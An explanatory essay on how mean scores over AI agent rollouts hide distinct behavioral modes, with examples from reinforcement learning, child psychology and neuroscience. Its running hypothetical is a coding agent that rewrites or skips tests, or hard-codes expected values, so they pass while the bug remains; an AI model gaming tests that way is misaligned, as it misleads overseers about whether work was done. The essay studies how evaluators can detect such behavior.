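# How averaging over rollouts hides distinct behaviors of an AI agent

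## Rollouts, summary scores and behavioral modes

An AI agent is a computer program that works on a task by choosing an action, observing the result and choosing again. Most agents today combine a large language model with software that lets it run commands, edit files or visit websites. The same agent can act differently each time it attempts the same task, so researchers often run it many times and publish the average score. The average makes agents easy to compare, but it can hide very different behavior in attempts that received the same score.

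Suppose a coding agent has to repair a bug in a Python library, and its evaluators start it 100 times from the same files with the same instructions. In 90 attempts the agent finds the faulty function and corrects it. In 6 it leaves the function alone and rewrites the failing tests so that they pass. In the other 4 it gives up. A grading script that runs the tests as the agent left them will record 96 passes, a success rate of 96%. Another agent that repairs the bug 96 times and gives up 4 times gets the same score. Anyone choosing between these agents would want to know that the first one rewrote the tests in 6 attempts, but they can't learn this from the success rate.

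The numbers are hypothetical, but researchers have catalogued the behavior. *TDFlow* (2025), a paper on test-driven coding agents, lists several such hacks, including changing a test so that it no longer checks the intended behavior, marking tests as skipped, and patching the program just enough to satisfy a test. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) uses the term "test-oracle tampering" for changes to whatever decides correctness, including the tests' input data and expected outputs. Such tampering is a form of reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. Editing a test file breaks the rules only when it makes a failing test pass while the bug remains. Coding agents routinely add tests along with a repair, and a human reviewer may welcome many of them, as *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) points out.

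### From one attempt to a published score

A task is a single test with fixed inputs and a criterion of success. A rollout, or run, is one complete attempt at the task. The trajectory is the recorded sequence of observations and actions in that rollout. For the coding agent, this includes every file it opened, every command it ran and every error message it got back. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the trajectory from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. A flight-booking agent may end its trajectory by saying that it booked a flight, but the outcome depends on whether the database contains a reservation.

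*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) treats an agent as a model combined with a scaffold, the software that passes instructions to the model and carries out its tool calls. The same model in a new scaffold is therefore a different agent. An agent's policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. Under such a policy, many trajectories are possible, some more likely than others, and each rollout is one sample from that distribution.

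The word "policy" comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards. There, researchers score a run by its return, the total reward that the agent collects in one episode:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Each R is the reward after one step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less (with γ = 1, the return is a plain sum). *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) uses a maze whose only reward is 1 point at the goal. With γ = 0.99, an agent that reaches the goal in 16 steps has a return of 0.86, and one that wanders and takes 200 steps has a return of about 0.14. Coding evaluations usually have a cruder score, 1 if the tests pass at the end and 0 if they fail.

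A benchmark is a collection of tasks, and its score is usually the share of them that the agent solves. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used example, gives agents bug reports and other issues from popular Python projects. It accepts a solution that makes the failing tests pass without breaking the others. Nearly all coding benchmarks use a fixed set of tests to judge solutions, according to *TestJack* (2026).

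In *Rollout Cards*, Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026) use the term reporting rule for the procedure that turns a set of rollouts into a published score. The rule covers how to grade each run, what to do with runs that crashed, and how to combine the rest. It applies to what they call a view, the part of each rollout that the analysis reads. For the 100 repair attempts, the view consists of test results and leaves out the list of changed files, which would expose the 6 rewritten tests. A better average of the same test results would therefore not expose them.

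### Why identical runs diverge

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each one, the model computes a probability for every possible token, and the software draws one at random using those probabilities. The temperature setting controls how strongly the draw favors the most likely tokens. Evaluators can make the draws repeatable by fixing the seed, the number that determines them, but Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this brittle because it works only for the exact same model.

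The environment also varies between runs: websites change, servers respond slowly, and a tool that worked in one run times out in the next. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes how a momentary spike in memory use can make the host system kill a run that would otherwise have succeeded. Anthropic's engineers also noticed, but did not formally measure, that pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because heavy traffic slows the model's responses.

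Some randomness in the model itself usually remains even at temperature 0, where the software always takes the most likely token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this to rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions affects the result: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server batches requests from several users, and the batch size can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. The reply to one user therefore depends slightly on how busy the server is. Engineers can remove this effect with routines that keep the same order for every batch size.

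Rounding matters at higher temperatures too. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) attributes most of the effect to tokens with probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8, because a tiny shift hardly affects a token that is almost certain or almost impossible. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026) lists random sampling and server batching as causes of nondeterminism, and acknowledges that an agent with one attempt per bug may solve a particular bug by chance.

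A single different token can change the course of a run, because the model conditions every later token on everything before it. Bjarnason and colleagues show this with two runs of one agent at temperature 0, on a task that required adding a method to the Paginator class of the web framework Django. The runs were identical for the first 93 tokens. Then one continued with a plan to search for the class and the other with a plan to check the source code. One run's first tool call searched a single file, and the other's searched a whole directory. The narrow search led the agent to put the method in the wrong place, which broke the file's syntax, while the broad search led to a correct solution. Abichandani and Chong (2026), in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, describe a general pattern in which independent runs from identical states behave inconsistently and the variability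 compounds over time.

However, an agent's runs can diverge without forming distinct groups. Runs that diverge at the 94th token may end in the same patch, or in a hundred slightly different patches with no gaps that would separate them into groups.

### Three meanings of "mode"

People who study agents use "mode" to mean at least three things. In statistics, a mode is a peak in a distribution, so if scores pile up near 20 and near 80, the distribution has two modes. In work on robots and other agents, a mode is often a cluster of similar trajectories. More loosely, it means the underlying plan or rule that the agent follows. Each of these can occur without the others, so finding one does not establish another.

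An agent might make exactly the same edit in every run, while one of the tests depends on timing and fails whenever the machine is busy. The scores would then have two peaks, at 0 and 1, even though the trajectories are all alike and the strategy never changes. Pass/fail grading can only produce peaks at 0 and 1, however many ways of acting the agent has.

The robotics paper *ODE Policy* (2026) gives an example of trajectory clusters. A robot can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, so its paths fall into two distinct groups. Both reach the goal, so the scores show a single peak, and "go around the obstacle" describes the strategy in either case. Whether averaging is harmful here depends on the quantity averaged. Averaging the two success rates loses nothing for someone who only cares whether the robot arrives, but averaging the two movements steers the robot straight into the obstacle.

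Differences in strategy are the hardest to see. A coding agent might repair a function properly in some runs and hard-code the values that the tests expect in others. Either way, it reads one file, edits it, runs the tests and stops with a pass. The scores and the order of actions are the same, so you have to read the edit to tell the runs apart. Even that isn't enough if the agent's rule is "repair the bug, and change the tests if that doesn't work". On a task where the repair always works, its trajectories look the same as those of an agent that would never change a test.

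Finer scores do not remove the problem, because the combined scores of two groups can have a single peak. When two equally large groups have bell-shaped distributions of the same width, the combined curve has two peaks only if the averages are more than two standard deviations apart (the standard deviation measures the spread within a group). In *Is Human Height Bimodal?*, Schilling, Watkins and Watkins showed that men's and women's heights are too close together to meet this condition, although statistics teachers often use them as an example of a two-peaked distribution. Likewise, if an agent used two strategies equally often, and they scored 60 and 70 on average, each with a standard deviation of 8, its scores would form one broad hump around 65.

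The number of peaks in the score distribution can also change while the behavior stays the same. Anthropic gives the example of a statistical task on which some models begin by installing large software libraries and others write the mathematics from scratch. The installation works when there is plenty of memory, but under a tight limit the run fails before the agent has started writing its solution. An agent that used each approach half the time could therefore show one peak with plenty of memory and two with little.

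A behavioral mode is a group of rollouts that share a way of acting and differ clearly from the agent's other rollouts. This is closest to a trajectory cluster, though rollouts in a mode may be alike in the content of an edit as well as in the order of steps. A minority mode is a behavioral mode that appears in a small share of rollouts. Together, the rollouts form a mixture, which is a distribution made of several weighted component distributions. For the coding agent at the start, the weights are 0.90 for repairing the bug, 0.06 for rewriting the tests and 0.04 for giving up. What counts as a "clear" difference depends on the comparison that the researcher chooses, so the list of modes partly depends on that choice.

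### Four levels of averaging

A published number may average over the steps within a run, repeated runs of one task, different tasks, separately trained copies of an agent, or several of these at once.

An average over steps, such as the reward per step or the share of commands that did something forbidden, describes a typical moment in one run. It suits behavior that recurs throughout the run, but not rare, irreversible acts. If an agent takes 200 steps and permanently deletes a customer database in one of them, its rate of harmful steps is only 0.5%.

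Averaging over runs of one task estimates the per-task success rate, or pass@1, which is the probability that the agent solves the task in one run. Agent evaluations also commonly use pass@k, the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k, the probability that all k succeed. A developer who can generate ten patches and keep a good one cares about pass@k, while a company whose customers each get one attempt cares more about pass^k. All three measures are computed from pass/fail verdicts, so a run that passes because the agent rewrote the tests raises all of them.

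*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) separates outcome consistency, whether repeated attempts at a task all succeed or all fail, from trajectory consistency, whether they take similar paths. The test-rewriting agent has high outcome consistency, unlike an agent that solves a maze once and fails it the next time, an example from *Defining AI Agents* (2026).

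Wang distinguishes two purposes for averaging over tasks. Someone who cares about these particular tasks, perhaps because they are important open problems, needs to account only for variation in the agent's answers. Someone estimating an underlying ability must also account for chance in which tasks the benchmark includes. For either purpose, the average hides how success is spread across the tasks. Rabanser and colleagues note that accuracy cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on specific tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate. An agent that always solves half the tasks and never solves the others scores 50%, and so does an agent with an even chance on every task. A user could learn which tasks not to give the first agent, but couldn't avoid the second agent's failures this way.

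Pooling tasks can also create apparent modes. Two peaks in a pooled plot of scores may only reflect an easy task and a hard one. An agent may act identically in every run of a task but differently across tasks, so *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026) treats consistency within a task and consistency across tasks as separate notions.

Averaging over trained copies is used mainly in reinforcement learning, where researchers train the same algorithm many times with different seeds. Patterson and colleagues compare an agent to an individual rat in a maze and a fully configured algorithm to the rat's subspecies. Copies differ because each starts from different random weights and learns from its own experience. The mean over copies is an estimate for the algorithm, which is useful to someone about to train a new agent, but it may not match any existing agent.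 In *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019) therefore use separate measures for variation between training runs, variation between rollouts of one fixed policy, and fluctuation over time within a training run.

Confusing differences between copies with differences between runs can lead to the wrong remedy. Suppose a lab trains ten copies of a coding agent, and one copy always rewrites the tests while the other nine never do. The pooled rate of test-rewriting is 10%, the same as if every copy did it in a tenth of its runs. The lab can discard the one copy in the first case, but has to change the training in the second.

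## What averaging does to scores and to curves

### The mean of a mixture

When an agent's runs fall into several behavioral modes, the mean score depends on how common each mode is and how well its runs score. Let w₁ be the share of runs in mode 1 and μ₁ the average score of those runs, and likewise for the other modes. The mean over all runs, M, is the weighted sum

M = w₁μ₁ + w₂μ₂ + w₃μ₃ + …

With only two modes, an ordinary one that averages μ₀ and a minority mode that averages μ₁ and has share w, this simplifies to

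M = μ₀ + w(μ₁ − μ₀)

M depends on the share w only through the product of w and the difference between the two modes' scores. If the minority mode grows from 10% to 20% of runs, M changes by a tenth of that difference. If both modes score the same, M does not change, however common the minority mode becomes. For example, the test-rewriting agent would still have a success rate of 96% if it rewrote the tests in all 96 of its passing runs.

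When the scores do differ, the mean score M rises as the higher-scoring mode becomes more common, even if that mode is unwanted. Suppose that scores run from 0 to 1, and that an agent works normally in 90% of runs, averaging 0.80, and breaks a rule in the other 10%, scoring 1.00. Then M is 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 1.00 = 0.82. If the agent breaks the rule twice as often, M rises to 0.84. If a developer fixes the rule-breaking, so that those runs become ordinary ones, M falls to 0.80, and a team that always keeps the version with the highest M would reject the fix.

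It is also impossible to work backward from M to the modes. These four hypothetical agents all have a mean of 0.82:

| Agent | Ordinary runs | Their mean score | Rule-breaking runs, all scoring 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0.82 | 0% |
| B | 90% | 0.80 | 10% |
| C | 80% | 0.775 | 20% |
| D | 60% | 0.70 | 40% |

If a lab's agent went from A to D over several updates, it would get worse at honest work and break the rule more often, but the published score would not change.

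Many evaluators publish a standard deviation next to the mean, so it's worth checking whether that helps. A run's distance from the overall mean has two parts, its distance from the mean of its own mode and that mode's distance from the overall mean:

score − M = (score − μₖ) + (μₖ − M)

The variance is the average of the square of this distance. Within any one mode the first part averages zero, so the cross term disappears from the square and two sums remain. With σₖ for the standard deviation inside mode k,

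variance = Σ wₖσₖ² + Σ wₖ(μₖ − M)²

The first sum is the variance within modes and the second is the variance between them. For two modes, the second equals w(1 − w)(μ₁ − μ₀)². For agent B it is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2² = 0.0036. If B's ordinary runs have a standard deviation of 0.10, the within-mode variance is 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, and the standard deviation over all runs is 0.112, compared with 0.100 without any rule-breaking. Hardly anyone would suspect a second mode from such a small difference. If the modes have equal means, the between-mode variance is zero, so a second mode changes the total variance only if its spread differs from the first's.

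For pass/fail scores on a single task, the standard deviation adds no information beyond the mean M, because the variance is always M(1 − M). An agent that passes 82% of the time has a variance of 0.1476 whether it has one mode of behavior or five.

### Averaged paths

Averaging movements can go wrong more visibly, since the mean of several paths may be a path that no run took or could take. The simplest case is the robot that passes an obstacle on either side, and an uneven split between the sides can make the problem harder to notice. Suppose the obstacle is 1 meter wide and every run passes either 1 meter to the right of its center (+1) or 1 meter to the left (−1). If 70% of runs go right, the mean position is 0.4, which is inside the obstacle. If 90% go right, the mean is 0.8, which clears the obstacle and looks sensible, although no run went that way and 10% passed on the other side.

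The mean path is also the one with the smallest average squared distance from the recorded paths. So a robot trained on both kinds of demonstration to minimize squared error can drive toward the obstacle. Averaging is safe when every position between two permitted positions is permitted. For example, if all the runs pass on the right, between 0.8 and 1.2 meters from the center, their mean passes on the right too. A similar cancellation can occur inside a model when two modes push its internal activity in opposite directions.

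Differences in speed can produce an impossible average even when every run follows the same route. Suppose a corridor goes 10 meters east, then turns north. At one moment, a fast run is 6 meters up the northern stretch, while a slow run is only 4 meters along the eastern one. Their mean position is 7 meters east and 3 meters north, inside a wall. Clustering is not needed here, and it should not find two modes. Averaging the runs' positions after equal distances instead of equal times puts the mean back in the corridor, apart from any small sideways differences. This does not fix the average in the obstacle example, where the runs take different routes.

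### Averaged curves

Timing matters even more for curves that follow some quantity through a run. Suppose a coding agent begins every run by working on the library, then at some step T gives up and works on the tests until the end. Record 0 for each step spent on the library and 1 for each step spent on the tests. Every run's curve is flat, jumps once and is flat again. The mean curve at step t is simply the share of runs that have switched by then. More generally, if a quantity jumps from level a to level b,

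mean at step t = a + (b − a) × P(T ≤ t)

where P(T ≤ t) is the probability that the switch has happened by step t. If the switches are spread evenly between steps 20 and 80, the mean climbs in a straight line for 60 steps, although each run changes in one. The slope depends on how much the switch times vary between runs, and not on how fast any run changes. Someone who took the curve for a gradual drift toward the tests would look for a cause that acts throughout the run, such as the growing amount of text the model has to read. The separate runs would direct attention to whatever happened just before each switch, perhaps a third failed repair.

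Averaging preserves some shapes. If every run's curve is a straight line, the mean is a straight line with the average starting level and the average slope. More generally, if the runs' curves are sums of the same fixed shapes in different amounts, the mean is a sum of those shapes in the average amounts. Averaging doesn't preserve the shape when runs switch at different times, because changing the switch time moves the curve sideways.

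Psychologists encountered this problem with learning curves, which usually show a group's average performance on each successive block of trials. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* recounts William Estes's warning in the 1950s that infinitely many sets of individual curves could produce the same mean curve, so averaged data generally can't show what form individual learning takes. The paper applies the warning to people who learn to sort objects into categories. They may discover the rule suddenly but at different times, and then each block's average mixes people who have the rule with people who don't. The paper also criticizes some of its authors' own published curves on these grounds.

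*Slow or sudden*, a review of learning research, traces similar complaints back to the 1930s. It attributes the view that animals learn slowly and gradually partly to group averaging. In 2004 Gallistel, Fairhurst and Balsam fitted a separate curve to each animal's data. They used the Weibull function, an S-shaped curve with one parameter for when performance rises and another for how abruptly it rises, and concluded that individual animals often went abruptly from untrained to trained performance.

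Later work supports part of this. *Improving Accuracy and Temporal Resolution of Learning Curve Estimation* has individual curves for 20 rodents. Most of the transitions took about 10 to 20 trials, and a few were almost immediate. The estimates used a 19-trial window, which could make a sudden change look spread over several trials. Several animals got temporarily worse after their first improvement, which a group average can also hide.

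But when Harris fitted Weibull functions to individual rats learning to approach a food tray, the changes looked less abrupt. Responding often began late and then increased relatively gradually. Harris could fit each rat's behavior equally well with a curve in which learning grows smoothly but produces no response until it crosses a threshold. So a group average can make learning look more gradual than it was, but that doesn't mean every animal learned in one jump, or that a jump in behavior reflects a jump in the underlying process.

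### One child, several strategies

Learning curves average over different individuals, whereas repeated runs of an agent are more like repeated trials of one individual. Averaging over one individual's trials can also mislead, as Siegler explains in *Transitions in Strategy Choices* (1988) using a 1987 experiment on children's addition.

At the time, many psychologists believed that first and second graders add small numbers by counting up from the larger one. For 3 + 6, a child would think "6, 7, 8, 9". If so, solution time should increase linearly with the smaller number. Researchers had confirmed this prediction in Europe and North America, for groups and for individual children. Siegler found the same linear increase when he averaged solution times over all trials.

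Siegler had also asked the children how they solved each problem. They described five strategies, and most used at least three. They reported counting up from the larger number on only 36% of trials. Siegler split the solution times by reported strategy. On trials where children said they had counted up, the smaller number accounted for 86% of the variance in solution times, more than in the pooled data. For each of the other strategies, it accounted for less than 40%.

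The mixture of five strategies looked like one of them, probably in part because the mix changed with the problem. Siegler notes that children most often recall the answer from memory when both numbers are small, and mainly count from one when both are large. Recalling is fast and counting from one is slow, so the average time would rise with the smaller number even on trials where nobody counted up from the larger number.

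The labels came from the children's own reports, and the separate timing patterns are a good reason to trust those reports. But in a later study by Siegler and Eric Jenkins, some children said they had counted from one when they had audibly started from the larger number. The researchers could check what the children said against video. An agent's account of its own strategy would need a similar check against its trajectory.

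### Aligning runs on the switch

If each run changes abruptly at its own time, one remedy is to estimate when each one changes, shift the runs so that the changes line up, and average again. In the coding example, the mean would then be 0 before the switch and 1 after it.

Aligning runs on the switch works well when the switch is easy to see, as when an agent opens a test file for the first time. With noisy records, alignment can make a gradual change look like a sudden switch. Suppose every run rises gradually with a lot of random fluctuation, and a program marks the steepest rise in each run as the switch. The noise will tend to be rising at those moments too, so it doesn't cancel there when the aligned runs are averaged, and the average shows a jump.

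This kind of ambiguity was central to a long dispute in neuroscience about the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a part of the monkey brain involved in choosing where to look. In the experiments, a monkey watches a cloud of dots, judges which way they are moving overall, and reports its choice with an eye movement. Averaged over trials, the firing rate of many LIP neurons ramps up or down while the monkey watches. Neuroscientists commonly interpreted the ramp as a running total of the evidence.

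Latimer, Yates and colleagues (2015), in *Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making*, proposed that the neurons' firing rates might instead jump once per trial, at varying times. They studied 40 neurons whose average responses ramped, and fitted two models to each. In one, the firing rate drifts randomly up or down until it reaches a bound. In the other, it jumps from an undecided level to a high or low one. When they aligned the trials on the estimated jumps, the average rate was flat before and after the jump.

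They acknowledged that this picture could not by itself rule out ramping, so they also compared the two models' predictions of the spikes on single trials. By a measure that allows for the number of parameters, the stepping model did better for 31 of the 40 neurons. The mean responses separated the models only weakly, with stepping accounting for 94% of their variation and ramping for 78%. The variance across trials separated them more clearly. Stepping accounted for 40% of its variation over time, while ramping predicted it worse than a flat line would. The split of the variance into two parts helps to explain why. The difference between trials that have jumped and trials that haven't adds to the variance, and this addition shrinks once nearly all of them have jumped the same way.

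Shadlen, Kiani and colleagues (2016) raised the main objection in *Comment on "Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps"*. They argued that the comparison was unfair because the stepping model could place its jump anywhere in the trial, while the ramping model had to start at a fixed time. They estimated that the monkey weighed the evidence for only 70 to 300 milliseconds of a trial lasting 500 to 1,000 milliseconds. If that period began at varying times, a real ramp would fit the stepping model better. They also pointed to experiments in which monkeys saw a sequence of shapes, each a separate piece of evidence, and the neurons' firing rates changed by a graded amount with each shape. Latimer and colleagues replied in *Response to Comment on "Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex"* that these criticisms concerned extrapolations they had never made.

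Another critique, *Cause for pause* (2016), proposed ramping models in which firing rates have a lower limit, and argued that these fit about half the neurons better. *Discrete stepping and nonlinear ramping dynamics underlie spiking* (2019) compared extended versions of the stepping and ramping models and found that each described a substantial fraction of neurons best. For many of the ramping neurons, the fitted ramp was so erratic that it was not very different from a step.

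New probes then let researchers record many neurons during the same decision. In *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision* (2023), Steinemann, Stine, Shadlen and colleagues recorded up to 203 LIP neurons at once in two monkeys and combined them into a single signal for each trial. The signal wandered up and down around an overall trend instead of stepping or climbing steadily, and its fluctuations were close to those a noisy running total would produce. This is strong evidence about the population but somewhat weaker evidence about individual neurons, because a sum over neurons that step at different times can also change gradually. Latimer and colleagues had raised that possibility in 2015.

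Single trials were worth examining whichever side was right about LIP. *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* compares LIP with the superior colliculus, an area that receives signals from it. The trial averages of the two areas look similar, apart from a burst in the colliculus just before the eye movement, but single trials revealed different processes. Studying agents is easier in one respect, because the trajectory contains every command, while a neuroscientist has to infer a firing rate from scattered spikes. People who study agents still have to give the gradual explanation as much freedom to fit the data as the abrupt one before comparing them.

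### Inferring which strategy is active

Alignment suits runs that switch once. For an individual that goes back and forth between strategies, researchers often use a hidden Markov model. It assumes that at each moment the individual is in one of a few states, which nobody can observe directly, and that each state has its own rule for choosing actions. A table of probabilities governs the changes, and the next state depends only on the current one. (A state here belongs to a stretch of a run, whereas a behavioral mode groups whole runs.)

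Ashwood, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *Mice alternate between discrete strategies during perceptual decision-making*, applied this to 37 mice. A striped pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen, at varying contrast, and the mouse turned a wheel to indicate the side. A correct answer earned water. The researchers used the first 90 trials of each session, when both sides were equally likely. In state k, the model gives the probability of choosing right as

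P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x·wₖ))

where x lists the stimulus, a constant, the mouse's previous choice and the previous correct side, and wₖ holds the weights that the state gives to them (these have nothing to do with the shares above). A state with a large weight on the stimulus produces accurate answers, and one with a large weight on the constant favors one side whatever is on the screen.

A computer fits the model by alternating between two calculations. The first uses the current estimates of the weights and switching probabilities, along with data from the whole session, to calculate how likely each state is on each trial. The second uses those likelihoods to improve the estimates. The computer repeats both until the fit stops improving.

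The fitted models had three states: one in which the mouse paid attention to the stimulus ("engaged"), one biased to the left and one biased to the right. The older explanation of mistakes on easy trials was that a mouse sometimes ignores the stimulus, as if it flipped a weighted coin before every trial. One mouse, with an overall accuracy of 80%, was engaged on 69% of trials and got 90% of those right. In the two biased states, which made up 15% and 16% of trials, it got 60% and 58% right. Weighting each state's accuracy by its share of trials gives the overall accuracy: 0.69 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.60 + 0.16 × 0.58 ≈ 0.80.

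So 80% describes none of the mouse's three states, and the mistakes came in clusters. For the median mouse, engaged periods lasted 24 trials and periods in the two biased states lasted 13 and 12. Under the coin-flip account, in which the mouse has a one-in-five chance of ignoring the stimulus on each trial, a lapse would last only 1.25 trials on average. The mice switched states at least once in 83% of 2,017 sessions. Yet Ashwood and colleagues showed with an example that a three-state model and a coin-flip model can produce the same curve of average choices against stimulus strength, so you have to look at the order of the trials to tell them apart.

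A hidden Markov model will divide any record into the number of states it is given, even if the record changes smoothly. Ashwood and colleagues therefore compared a three-state model with one whose weights drift gradually, and the three-state model predicted held-out choices better for all 37 mice. The two models did about equally well on artificial data with gradual changes, so the comparison doesn't seem to favor discrete states automatically. The researchers chose three states partly for convenience. Models with four and five states predicted slightly better, but the fourth state mostly split the engaged state into two similar ones.

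The states are also easier to trust when they match data the model wasn't given. In all 37 mice, response times were distributed differently in the engaged state than in the biased ones, and the most extreme times were associated with the biased states. *Decision-making dynamics are predicted by arousal and uninstructed movements* links mice's performance states to how alert they are and how they move. *Diurnal rhythms of choice*, a study of rats, fitted two kinds of hidden Markov model and found that their states overlapped more than expected by chance in every animal. This agreement is weaker evidence than the response times, because both models analyze the same decisions and assume discrete states.

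For an AI agent, the method best suits one long run, or a series of tasks in which the agent keeps its memory. Benchmark runs normally start fresh, so there is no reason for a strategy to persist from one run to the next.

*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) uses methods from animal research to study agents trained by reinforcement learning. The agents live in ForageWorld, a simulated 96-by-96 grid with a new layout in every episode, where they have to find food and water, sleep and avoid predators. They earn reward by keeping health, food, water and energy above half of the maximum. Trained agents first explored in widening loops, then returned directly to places where they had found food. Nobody programmed these phases, and an average over the episode would merge them.

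The researchers also clustered the agent's step sizes and turning angles over windows of seven time steps, which gave short-range, mid-range and long-range movement states. Short-range movement tended to occur near food and mid-range movement when predators were around. These links make the states more believable, but they would also appear if the agent's range varied continuously with its surroundings. A comparison with a gradual model, like the one Ashwood and colleagues made, could distinguish separate states from continuous variation.

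Early in training, agents stayed near their starting point for long periods. After about 20,000 rounds of training, they abruptly began to travel farther, make more tools and balance food against water. The reward curves showed only part of this change. In another comparison, agents that could see only forward ended up performing similarly to those that could see all around, but often searched in denser, more local patterns. The distribution of trained agents' returns can also have two separate peaks.

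### When the mean is the right number

None of this makes the mean a bad statistic. There is a good argument for using it to choose between agents, and it has three premises:

1. The value of a run is linear in its score, so that each extra point is worth the same.
2. The score captures everything about the run that matters.
3. There will be many runs, and they are independent of each other.

By the first two premises, a run with score s is worth c + ds, where c and d are constants and d is positive. The expected value of n runs is n(c + dM), so the agent with the higher mean has the higher expected value, and its modes matter only through their effect on M. Under the third premise, the actual total will probably be close to the expected one, because the standard deviation of an average over n independent runs is σ/√n. If all three premises hold, it is a mistake to reject the agent with the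 higher mean because its scores have two peaks.

With graded scores, the value of a run is often not linear in its score. Suppose a company can use a program only if it scores at least 0.90. An agent that always scores 0.82 is useless to the company, while one that scores 0.64 half the time and 1.00 the other half has the same mean but is useful in half its runs. With pass/fail scores, the value of a single run is always linear in its score, since there are only two possible scores and a straight line passes through any two points. Linearity can still fail when the value depends on several runs together, for instance when one success is enough.

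Rule-breaking is mainly a problem for the premise that the score captures everything. The mean can account for rule-breaking if the score includes a penalty for it. If each broken rule subtracts h points, agent B from the table has a mean of 0.82 − 0.1h, and an agent that scores 0.80 and never breaks the rule is better whenever h is more than 0.2. This adjusted mean ranks the agents correctly, but to calculate it, somebody has to find out which runs broke the rule and decide how bad that is. The original scores contain neither piece of information. Test-rewriting would need an even larger correction, because the score of 1.00 is false when the bug remains.

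Even if the score is complete and value seems linear in it, the number of runs matters to anyone who can't absorb a bad result. Each run has the same expected value whether there is one or a thousand, but a company that migrates its customer database only once gets a single draw from the distribution. It may reasonably accept a lower mean to reduce its risk, which means value isn't linear for that company.

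Independence is easy to overestimate. Copies of one agent share the same weights and may meet the same trigger, such as a faulty software update that makes honest repairs impossible. If every pair of runs has a correlation ρ, the variance of the average over n runs is

(σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

As n grows, the variance of the average approaches ρσ² instead of zero. With a correlation of 0.1, the average of 10,000 runs varies about as much as the average of 10 independent ones. The correlation doesn't change the expected total, but it makes bad runs cluster, much as the mice's mistakes did.

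The argument also assumes that future runs will have the same mix of modes as the tested ones. Suppose agent B moves to a workplace with harder bugs, where it breaks the rule in 40% of runs and the score of its ordinary runs drops to 0.70. Its mean is still 0.82, and a company that monitors only the mean would conclude that the agent had coped well with the move.

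## Score distributions in reinforcement learning

### What the error band means

Reinforcement learning researchers usually train several agents with different seeds, run each for many episodes (attempts at the task), and publish the mean return with an error band.

Running an episode takes little computation, and *Beyond Expected Return* (Flageat, Lim and Cully, 2023) describes about 200 rollouts per policy as common practice. Training takes much more computation, and most papers have only 3 to 10 training runs per task, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021). Five runs on each of about 50 Atari games can take more than 1,000 days on one graphics processor.

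The error band can mean very different things. A standard deviation describes how much the scores differ from each other, while a confidence interval describes how uncertain the mean is. A common 95% confidence interval is

mean ± t × s/√n

where s is the standard deviation of the scores, n is the number of runs, and t is a multiplier that depends on n (4.30 for 3 runs, 2.26 for 10 and 1.96 for 1,000).

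Suppose an agent scores 0 in half its runs and 100 in the other half. The standard deviation is about 50 however many runs there are, but the confidence interval for the mean narrows from roughly 50 ± 36 after 10 runs to 50 ± 3 after 1,000. More runs give a more precise estimate of the mean, even though the agent never scores 50. Chan and colleagues reject confidence intervals as a measure of spread because the intervals narrow as runs are added, even when the scores vary just as much.

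### Means that few runs come near

In *Let's Play Again*, Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019) trained agents on five Atari games with three standard algorithms (a2c, acktr and ppo2), using 10 seeds for each combination, and had every trained agent play 100 games. On Q\*bert, the a2c agents averaged 2425.4 ± 53.8. Most games ended well below or well above this average, and scores near it were among the least common, although the small margin suggests they were typical. If the margin is the standard error (s/√n) over all 1,000 games, the standard deviation was about 1,700.

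The Q\*bert scores of a single trained a2c agent had two peaks. On Space Invaders, two peaks appeared only when Clary and colleagues pooled scores from agents trained with different seeds. Someone who wants an agent for Space Invaders can therefore test several and keep a good one, but an a2c agent for Q\*bert will have low-scoring games whatever its seed. Agents trained with acktr and ppo2 didn't have two peaks on Q\*bert, so the game is probably not the cause. But two peaks in the scores don't establish that an agent has two ways of playing.

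A mean can also be uninformative when the scores don't form separate peaks. On Breakout, the average score was 209.3 ± 3.2, but individual scores covered nearly the whole range possible in the first level.

Patterson and colleagues studied variation between training runs on a much larger scale. They trained 1,000 agents on Mountain Car, a task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The agents used DQN (deep Q-network), an algorithm in which a neural network learns to estimate the return from each possible action. After 100,000 steps of training, the mean return was about −425. The most common return was about −450, and a smaller group of agents got about −250. If every agent had scored one of these two values, one in eight would have been in the better group, since −450 + 0.125 × 200 = −425. The mean is close to the larger group's return, so reporting it alone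 would hide the better agents, which a developer would most want to keep.

The shape of such a distribution also depends on when the experimenters stop a failing run. In Mountain Car, the agent normally loses 1 point per step. Agents could wander for thousands of steps in the original version, but a later version ends each episode after 200. Patterson and colleagues tested another algorithm with limits of 200, 500 and 10,000 steps, and found that short limits made the mean look better and the variation much smaller.

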